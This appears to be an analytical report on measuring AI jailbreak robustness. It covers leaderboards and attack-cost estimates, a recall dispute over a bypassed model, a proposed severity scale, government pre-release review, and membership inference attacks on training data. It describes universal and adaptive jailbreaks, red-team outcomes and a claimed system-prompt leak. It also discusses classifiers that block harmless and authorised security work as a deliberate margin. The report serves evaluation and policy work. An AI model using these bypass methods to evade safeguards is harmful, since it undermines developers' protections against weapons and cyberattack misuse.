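The graders judged whether answers were specific and relevant, but nobody checked whether they were correct. The test therefore measures how often safeguards fail, but doesn't show how much the answers would help an attacker.

### Cost as a measure of robustness

Safeguards that cannot stop every attacker may still make an attack too slow or expensive for most of them, which is why some testers measure robustness by cost. Others measure how long an attack takes. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, although testers eventually broke every system.

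FAR.AI's $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who tries attacks one at a time, checks the promising ones on about 100 requests and keeps the first that passes. Many of the jailbreaks found are variations on one idea, and the estimate accounts for this too. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, the average is $24 but the estimate is $206, rising to $954 if the attacker skips the quick first check. The models keep the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the figures are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

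They also cover only the API fees of an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they don't account for the risk that the company notices the attack.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI gives a lower bound of about $14,200. The bound uses the same logic as the 3/n rule. After 1,000 random attacks with no universal jailbreak, up to 0.3% of the possible combinations could still be one, or roughly 300,000 in a pool of more than 100 million. All four models get the same bound in biology, which suggests that it depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of any company's safeguards.

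The bound does not cover adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because of their cost. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zero for Fable 5 is therefore compatible with the bypass that Amazon reported.

### The Minimal Standard and whether the gaps can be closed

FAR.AI also proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A company meets the standard if its defences prevent any known or easily found version of these attacks from reliably producing usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet it.

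A failure shows that attackers can break the model with methods that competitors already stop. A pass is much weaker evidence, because version 1.0 omits adaptive attacks and covers a limited range of harms. The leaderboard also would not count an attack as universal if it worked on 70% of the requests in an area.

In the launch post, FAR.AI argues that every company could meet the standard now, and calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". Its reasons are that all the successful attacks belong to known types, the defences against them are public, and competitors already use those defences in their products.

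All four companies blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model began to answer. Google blocked nearly all of them but almost none in the other four areas, so it had a working screen for biology and had not extended it to the rest. SpaceXAI improved in biology between models. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other areas, Grok 4.5 was as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker.

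It is less clear which defences a company should copy. OpenAI blocked no more than about 11% of the plain requests on chemistry and explosives before GPT-5.6 Sol answered, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model in those areas either. Refusal training or checks on the answers may have provided most of the protection, but outsiders cannot tell. A direct test would be to add one of the public defences to a weak model and repeat the attacks, but Timm and colleagues report no such experiment.

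Copying these layered defences may also take longer than "already in use" suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced theirs in May and July 2025, and Timm and colleagues credit the results to more than a year of improvements since then. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes "multiple weeks" of finding and fixing weaknesses before that one release.

The leaderboard also doesn't show how often safeguards block harmless requests, because FAR.AI sent none. Anthropic blocked every plain request in all five areas before Fable 5 could answer, but a filter that blocked all chemistry questions would have scored just as well. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that avoids this problem by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless ones it answers.

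The argument is weakest for models with public weights. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 98–100% of the time. DeepSeek could add filters to its own service, but not to the copies that other people run. FAR.AI warns that an attacker refused by one model will try another. If Google and SpaceXAI fixed the gaps in their safeguards, that attacker could still use an open-weight model and would lose only whatever extra ability the closed models have.

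So the evidence supports a limited version of FAR.AI's claim, that a company that controls access to its model can stop cheap, known attacks. Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, does not claim much more. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call current safeguards "not robust" but note that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it.

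Newer models do well on some other tests. Security vendor F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank Grok 4.7 High third, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt about biological weapons succeeds at 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither F5 nor Gray Swan used FAR.AI's attacks, so these scores don't show whether the newer models would meet the Minimal Standard.

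### Many harmful answers, no universal jailbreak

Fable 5 looks less secure in a larger campaign. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes how the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud and harassment to hacking and child safety. Another AI model wrote the attacks without help from a human expert. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed.

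| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harmful answers, all attacks | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |
| Attempts, all attacks | 66,954 | 66,374 | 15,652 |
| Success rate, the two attack types used on all three | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot attack | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any answer, same two types | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

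The totals in the first row are not comparable because Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four attack types. It did worst on those two. Much of Fable 5's advantage against the adaptive attack came from returning no answer. Among attempts that got an answer, the three models' rates were 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%. For the one-shot attack, the rates among answered attempts still differed clearly, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%.

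However, Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised both success rates about equally, whereas the one-shot rate rose far more. But a more skilful attacker might gain most when it has only one try. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but nobody has done so. Franco still concludes that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5 but considers the size of the gap uncertain.

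Fable 5 could produce 620 harmful answers even though FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak against it, because different attacks can unlock different requests. If 72 attacks each unlocked a different one of an area's 72 requests, the model would give a harmful answer to every request, but each attack would have a success rate of only 1.4%, far below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. Franco's adaptive attacker wrote new prompts for each request, so its successes came from separate attacks. Within a single subject, cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8 gave 134 confirmed harmful answers under the two shared attack types, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested the model. The contractors who tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic also found no universal jailbreak, although Franco counted 1,282 harmful answers from that model.

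The studies also covered different subjects. Their clearest overlap was cybersecurity, where Franco confirmed only four harmful answers from Fable 5 under the shared attack types, a rate of 0.28%. Most of the other confirmed answers concerned subjects that FAR.AI did not test, such as misinformation and discrimination.

The product's classifiers are harder to compare because FAR.AI attacked the companies' services with their filters running, while Franco reached the models through an outside gateway. Franco says the study does not model production safeguards such as system prompts, output filters and monitoring, which would lower the rates. Some filtering may still have been on, since 44% of the shared attempts on Fable 5 drew an empty response, and Franco does not establish whether the model or a filter was responsible.

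The choice of grader also changes the results. The strictest of Franco's five judges confirmed 20% of the flagged answers it reviewed, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. If all five had to agree, Fable 5.1's rate would fall from 8.19% to 4.11%. If one vote were enough, it would rise to 9.91%, and Opus 4.8 would be the least robust model instead, at 10.39%. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule. As in FAR.AI's test, the judges could only remove false alarms, because they never reviewed answers that a first automated check had passed as harmless. The true rates may therefore be higher.

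Which result matters more depends on the harm. Someone developing a weapon needs many answers that fit together, and a universal jailbreak makes each of them easy to get. A single answer may be enough to help a swindler or encourage self-harm, and Franco's attacker usually got it within one or two rounds. A scale from the Frontier Model Forum would capture some of these differences. It grades a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

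### One attempt and 200 attempts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons between unlike quantities. Attack success rates are all percentages, so they look comparable even when they measure different things. An article on the technology site VentureBeat about two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, shows how this happens.

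The article compares the two companies' system cards and puts their attack success rates in one table. For a single attempt in coding, it lists 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5. The 89% comes from two outside firms' tests of the unpatched model, not from OpenAI's card, and the article itself says that the rate fell below 1% within two weeks of patching. The 4.7% also seems mislabeled. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes it to a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, which Anthropic lists in its card under tool use, separately from the coding tests. The table thus compares attempts to hijack an agent with attempts to get forbidden answers from a chatbot.

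Even on one test, the attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Opus 4.5's rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. OpenAI's cards mostly reported single attempts, while Anthropic's adaptive tests allowed up to 200. VentureBeat acknowledges that single-attempt results measure a casual attacker's first try, while the adaptive tests measure a persistent attacker's eventual success.

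No formula reliably converts between the single-attempt success rate and the rate over many attempts. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured rate for 100 attempts is far lower, at 63.0%, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others. Without knowing how much the scenarios vary, a reader cannot tell whether a model with a 1% single-attempt rate is safer than one that fails 50% of the time within 200 attempts. The first model would fail 87% of the time within 200 attempts if they were independent.

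A card avoids this problem if it reports the success rates for both single and repeated attempts on the same test. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer: 17.8% succeeded on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with extra safeguards. In a coding test of the same model, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke a model, but 26% of the participants (1,179 of 4,508) broke one at least once.

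Giving the attacker a longer conversation can change which model looks safer. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could keep trying. Opus 4.5 failed 2.19% of the time on single messages and GPT-5.4 failed 2.74%, but in conversations their failure rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models, however, failed less often in conversations than on single messages.

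## Claude Fable 5: released, withdrawn and restored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later to comply with a US government order, and restored it on 1 July. Before the launch, its testers had mainly looked for a universal jailbreak and found none. The government acted on a report of a much narrower bypass. Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass had to be to justify a recall.

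Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. In the system card for the two products, Anthropic called the model the strongest at hacking it had evaluated. It still placed the model in Tier 1, the lower of its two tiers for cyberattacks, but added new classifiers to Fable 5 before offering it to the public, so the decision to release it depended on how well those classifiers worked.

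### Testing before the launch

Most testers tried to make the model complete hacking tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed at one, the likely reason was its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
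| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
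| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful requests, then parts of longer attacks |

The 1,000 hours of outside testing are thus mostly evidence about a different model. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5, but the detector that reads the model's internal activity must be trained separately for each model. The participants also faced limits that real attackers would not. They had no API access, so they could not automate attacks on a large scale, and they could not rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it.

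Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under that model's ordinary safeguards and 5% with Fable 5. The drop is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger. They still had gaps, even against a user who made no effort to evade them. In one exploit-writing test, the classifiers missed 3 of 410 sessions and flagged the other 407 after an average of 27 turns.

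The most worrying finding came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested the final launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agents, and the model sometimes carried out several steps of an attack. They could not yet get it to complete long tasks reliably, but they were still modifying the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because its staff had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

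Anthropic had written in the card that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's progress was close to that limit. No tester had found a universal jailbreak by 9 June, but the most successful team had not finished its search. Anthropic disclosed this in the card and released the model anyway, because it believed that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that monitoring would catch attacks the classifiers missed.

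### Two bypass claims and a recall

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what appeared to be the model's system prompt.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It said Pliny had persuaded the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, a weakness of nearly all language models, without bypassing the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious harms. It also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public.

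Part of this dispute is about what "jailbreak" means. Refusal training is a safeguard too, so if Pliny got past it, that was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic reserves the term for attacks that bypass its core protections and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon. Whether Pliny's answers met that definition is a factual question, but SecurityWeek cites no independent expert who assessed them.

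Researchers at Amazon made the second claim, which reached the US government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter applying export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

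Accounts of what Amazon had found differ. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's fuller account of 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

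*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a less favourable account. According to the report, researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, and the government stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic does not mention having had a chance to act first. Much of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the finding look minor.

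The company complied but objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. FAR.AI's July results support this, since Google and SpaceXAI were both selling models vulnerable to universal jailbreaks. However, those models were less capable than Fable 5, and a government might reasonably worry more about a small flaw in a stronger model's safeguards.

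### Whether the safeguard failed

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic repeated Amazon's work with less capable models, and several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

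If those tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave almost no uplift, which is a strong argument against treating the report itself as a national emergency. It does not show that the safeguard worked. In its own pre-launch tests, Anthropic counted a completed task as a successful jailbreak even though older models could do the same task. By that rule, Amazon's researchers had also found a jailbreak, though a narrow one.

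Anthropic replies that the behaviour was a borderline case, which its classifiers blocked only out of caution. That fits the vulnerability finding better than the exploit code. In a more detailed description of the classifiers, published after the model's return, Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
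| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow in general, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, managing updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Finding flaws that GPT-5.5 can also find is low-risk under this scheme. Writing an exploit appears to be high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports. It therefore seems the classifiers should have stopped the single piece of exploit code, however easy it was to produce elsewhere.

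The comparison with weaker models also does not show what else the technique could have unlocked, because it used simple flaws that every model can find. Stronger models have a large advantage on harder problems, such as the Firefox exploit test, where Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. If Amazon's technique had worked on tasks like those, the uplift would have been considerable. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but does not describe trying it on tasks that only those models can do.

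According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes this verdict to Anthropic. A verdict published by CAISI itself could have settled the matter, but the center may not have been free to publish one. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, by the law scholar Tillipman (2026), cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI in June to stop reporting publicly on its assessments.

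### The new classifier and the safety margin

To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

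The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The company does not say how many trials it ran or how many variations of the technique it tried. The figure therefore shows that Anthropic fixed this bypass, but gives little indication of how well the classifier would stop someone who knows about the fix and looks for a way around it.

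When the classifier blocks a request, the product notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. That model could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code, so some users may still get what Amazon's researchers got. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of keeping attackers from using Fable 5's additional abilities, but it would make little sense if the outputs in the report had been the danger.

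The fix also made Fable 5's classifiers block more harmless requests. Anthropic had always set them to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, an arrangement it calls a safety margin. Classifiers misjudge some requests near the line they draw between safe and dangerous ones, so a larger margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but stops more programmers who are doing ordinary work. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

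The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour, and a wide margin makes that behaviour more likely to be harmless, so the attacker may still not get the outputs Anthropic most wants to block. Anthropic classes all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor ones of this kind.

But a wide margin makes jailbreak reports harder to interpret. If a company blocks many harmless requests, people can find many harmless bypasses, so a cautious company may collect more reports than a careless one. The company can also play down an embarrassing report by saying afterwards that the behaviour was inside the margin. Anthropic's published categories make that harder in future, but they came out only after the dispute over Amazon's report.

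It is unclear how many harmless requests the margin stops. At the launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so up to 5% involved at least one handover to Opus 4.8. That figure does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it predates the new classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often.

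Fable 5's very low rate of ordinary refusals does not settle this either, because the harmless prompts in that test covered general policy areas, and a request that Opus 4.8 answers instead does not count as a refusal, even though the user gets a weaker model than the one they chose. Security professionals are affected most, because Anthropic blocks authorised attack testing as well as criminal attacks until it can better identify legitimate users. The company reduced part of this problem in Fable 5.1.

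### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no shared scale for rating the severity of a jailbreak. In July, the company published an early draft of one it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

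An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes, which overlap with the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's scale:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It earns the top score if it produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
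- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models a person who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores zero.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic allows assessors to raise this level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the model reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others. This rule limits a company's ability to argue for a lower level, though the company can still influence the scores on the four axes.

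Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

A moving baseline makes sense for estimating present danger, because an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that reveals only what a free scanner would find. But the baseline includes other AI models. If a competitor releases an equally capable model that freely helps with attacks, a jailbreak of Fable 5 gives attackers less that is new, so its severity score falls even though Fable 5 is no harder to break. To judge whether a safeguard works, testers would need a separate record of what it was supposed to block and how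 often it succeeded.

The score for Amazon's finding depends heavily on the first axis. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce everything in the report, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak that led to the recall was CJS-0. An assessor who considered what the technique might unlock on harder tasks could reach a different result. Under the draft, assessors consider the capabilities that a jailbreak unblocks, but an assessor who sees only a few outputs has to guess at the rest. Anthropic would also base its response to a bad report on a scale it helped to write, so scores from an outside assessor would be more credible.

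The discoverability score is also open to question. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero, but another attacker may be close to finding it independently. The UK institute's red-teamers found their first jailbreak within hours, and keeping it secret would not have made it any harder for somebody else to find.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. It describes the government's concern as the risk that a jailbroken frontier model could put offensive hacking abilities in the wrong hands. A common scale would let officials say how much ability, and in whose hands, would justify a recall. So far, Anthropic has specified a response only for the most severe class, promising to start adding protections as soon as it confirms the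 severity. It has not set a level at which it would withdraw a model, and the government has not adopted the scale as a test for recalls.

### Government access before release

Ten days before the recall, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a system becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have crossed it. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. The period is tied to the partners' access, so it is not necessarily a 30-day wait before public release.

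Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access. Tillipman reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after technology leaders objected, partly because they feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

The US government already had a civilian programme for testing models. CAISI and its predecessor had been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic under public agreements since 2024. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined, and CAISI reported more than 40 completed assessments. Anthropic says the government also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. This early access did not prevent the recall, and officials had not published a rule for what they would accept.

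Critics soon argued that the voluntary system amounted to licensing. In October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, which appeared in the legal publication Lawfare. He had set out the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created it, but argues that the steps together did. On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

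People with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary preapproval regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the "worst version" of licensing because the government acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based" in remarks that PYMNTS reported.

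Tillipman's argument does not depend on export controls. The large developers all want to sell to the government, and an agency can favour bidders whose models have gone through the review, or require it in a contract. Developers would then submit to the review without any law compelling them. FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services, similarly began as guidance and became a practical condition for selling those services to federal agencies.

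The events of June and July are the strongest evidence for calling this licensing. OpenAI sought the government's agreement to a wider launch two weeks after a competitor lost its best product, so its cooperation was hardly voluntary. But the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, not the order's review process, which agencies reportedly did not finish designing until August. The two cases show that the government can stop or delay a release, but not that every developer of a covered model must wait for approval.

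Some critics wanted more mandatory oversight, provided it had a proper legal basis. A week before the recall, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order had the right structure but should have made it mandatory. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. He accepts that acting against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to one administration holding this power in secret.

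Secrecy has a practical justification, because developers could train a model to do well on a published test. Tillipman accepts confidential test questions but not a confidential standard. She wants CAISI to publish the general method, accredited outside testers to apply it, and the NSA to supply the classified details of the threat. The current order gives a company no right to appeal its designation.

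When Conner wrote in October, the administration had still not published the framework. He could not tell which models it covers, or whether a participating developer may also share its model with foreign governments. Such sharing matters for the quality of testing because a foreign government's institute came closest to a universal jailbreak before Fable 5's launch.

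## Membership inference with reference models

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about what attackers could get the model to do. Leaks of training data are a separate risk. The most widely used test for them is membership inference, in which a tester tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data.

Revealing only that a record was in a model's training data can do harm. If a hospital trained a model on notes about patients with one disease, anyone who could show that a particular person's note was in the data would learn that person's diagnosis. Some attacks that recover training text also rely on membership inference to tell real training text from invented text.

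### The membership game and the loss threshold

Researchers usually define the test as a game. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which a challenger draws a training set at random from a large pool of data, trains a model on it and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger picks either an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same pool. The challenger gives the example to the attacker, who can query the model and draw more data from the pool before guessing whether the example was in the training set.

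The attacker gives each example a score and flags it as a member if the score is above a cut-off. The true positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates.

The simplest score is the model's loss. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on the text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an attacker might flag every text whose loss is below a fixed threshold as training data.

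Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. A standard software licence will have a low loss in almost any model that has seen similar licences, while a page of unusual surnames may still have a high loss after training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that attacks using the same loss threshold for every text therefore cannot reliably distinguish easy non-members from hard members.

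Carlini and colleagues tried the loss threshold on an image classifier, and it was right 60% of the time. The 1% of images with the lowest loss were those the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, but only 48% of them were. Of the 1% with the highest loss, none were. The threshold could therefore show that an image was absent from the training data, but not that it was present. On a small language model, it was right exactly half of the time.

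Average accuracy can also make an attack look too weak. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everybody else, while another is right about each person 50.05% of the time. Both are 50.05% accurate, but the first exposes some people and the second is practically useless. The AUC, which is the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, has the same weakness. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack, but it averages over all cut-offs, including those that falsely flag half of the non-members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

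### How LiRA uses reference models

Carlini and colleagues' own method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), judges each text by a standard of its own. The attacker trains many reference models in the same way as the target, which is the model under test. The attack then has four steps:

1. Draw random halves of a large pool of texts and train one reference model on each half. Each text then appears in the training data of about half the models, so the same set of models can serve for every text.
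2. Measure every reference model's loss on the text in question.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on the text and another to the losses of those that did not. Each curve needs only a mean and a variance.
4. Measure the target's loss on the text and calculate the ratio Λ = p(loss | in) / p(loss | out), where the two terms are the heights of the two curves at that loss.

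If Λ is 10, the target's loss fits the "in" models ten times better than the "out" models.

Suppose reference models have an average loss of 3.20 on a local news story if they did not train on it and 2.95 if they did, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both cases. If the target's loss is 2.95, Λ is about 23. For a common software licence, suppose the averages are 0.50 and 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target's loss is 0.49, Λ is only 1.02. A fixed loss threshold would flag the licence first because its loss is lower, whereas LiRA would flag the news story and provide almost no evidence that the target trained on the licence.

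By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test using the same evidence catches more members at a given false positive rate than one based on the likelihood ratio. This result applies when the attacker knows the two distributions. LiRA only estimates them, and another test may do better if the real losses do not follow a bell curve. For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues had to transform the model's confidence to make its distribution roughly bell-shaped.

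They also describe a version that needs less computation. It uses only models trained without the text and checks whether the target model is unusually confident on the text compared with them. An attacker can train those models before knowing which texts to test. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version's true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's with the same number of reference models.

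Carlini and colleagues could train one of their image classifiers in six minutes, which made it practical to train 256 reference models. For their only test on a language model, they trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 passes over half a million sentences. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 1.4% of the member sentences, compared with 8.4% and 27.6% of the members in two image datasets. The loss threshold found 0.1% of the member sentences, the same as guessing.

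### Scaling the attack to a billion parameters

That left open whether language models are hard to attack or whether researchers had only tried weak or small attacks. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The texts came from C4, a large collection of web pages, and averaged about 400 tokens. In the largest experiment, each model trained on about 50 million texts from a pool of about 100 million.

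Increasing the number of reference models from 1 to 8 raised LiRA's AUC by 13.3%, and increasing it from 8 to 64 raised the AUC by another 7.6%. Going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. The study then used 128 reference models, so each text was in the training data of about 64 of them and absent from that of the rest. A rival attack called RMIA did better than LiRA with 4 to 16 reference models, which makes it a better choice for a tester with less computing power.

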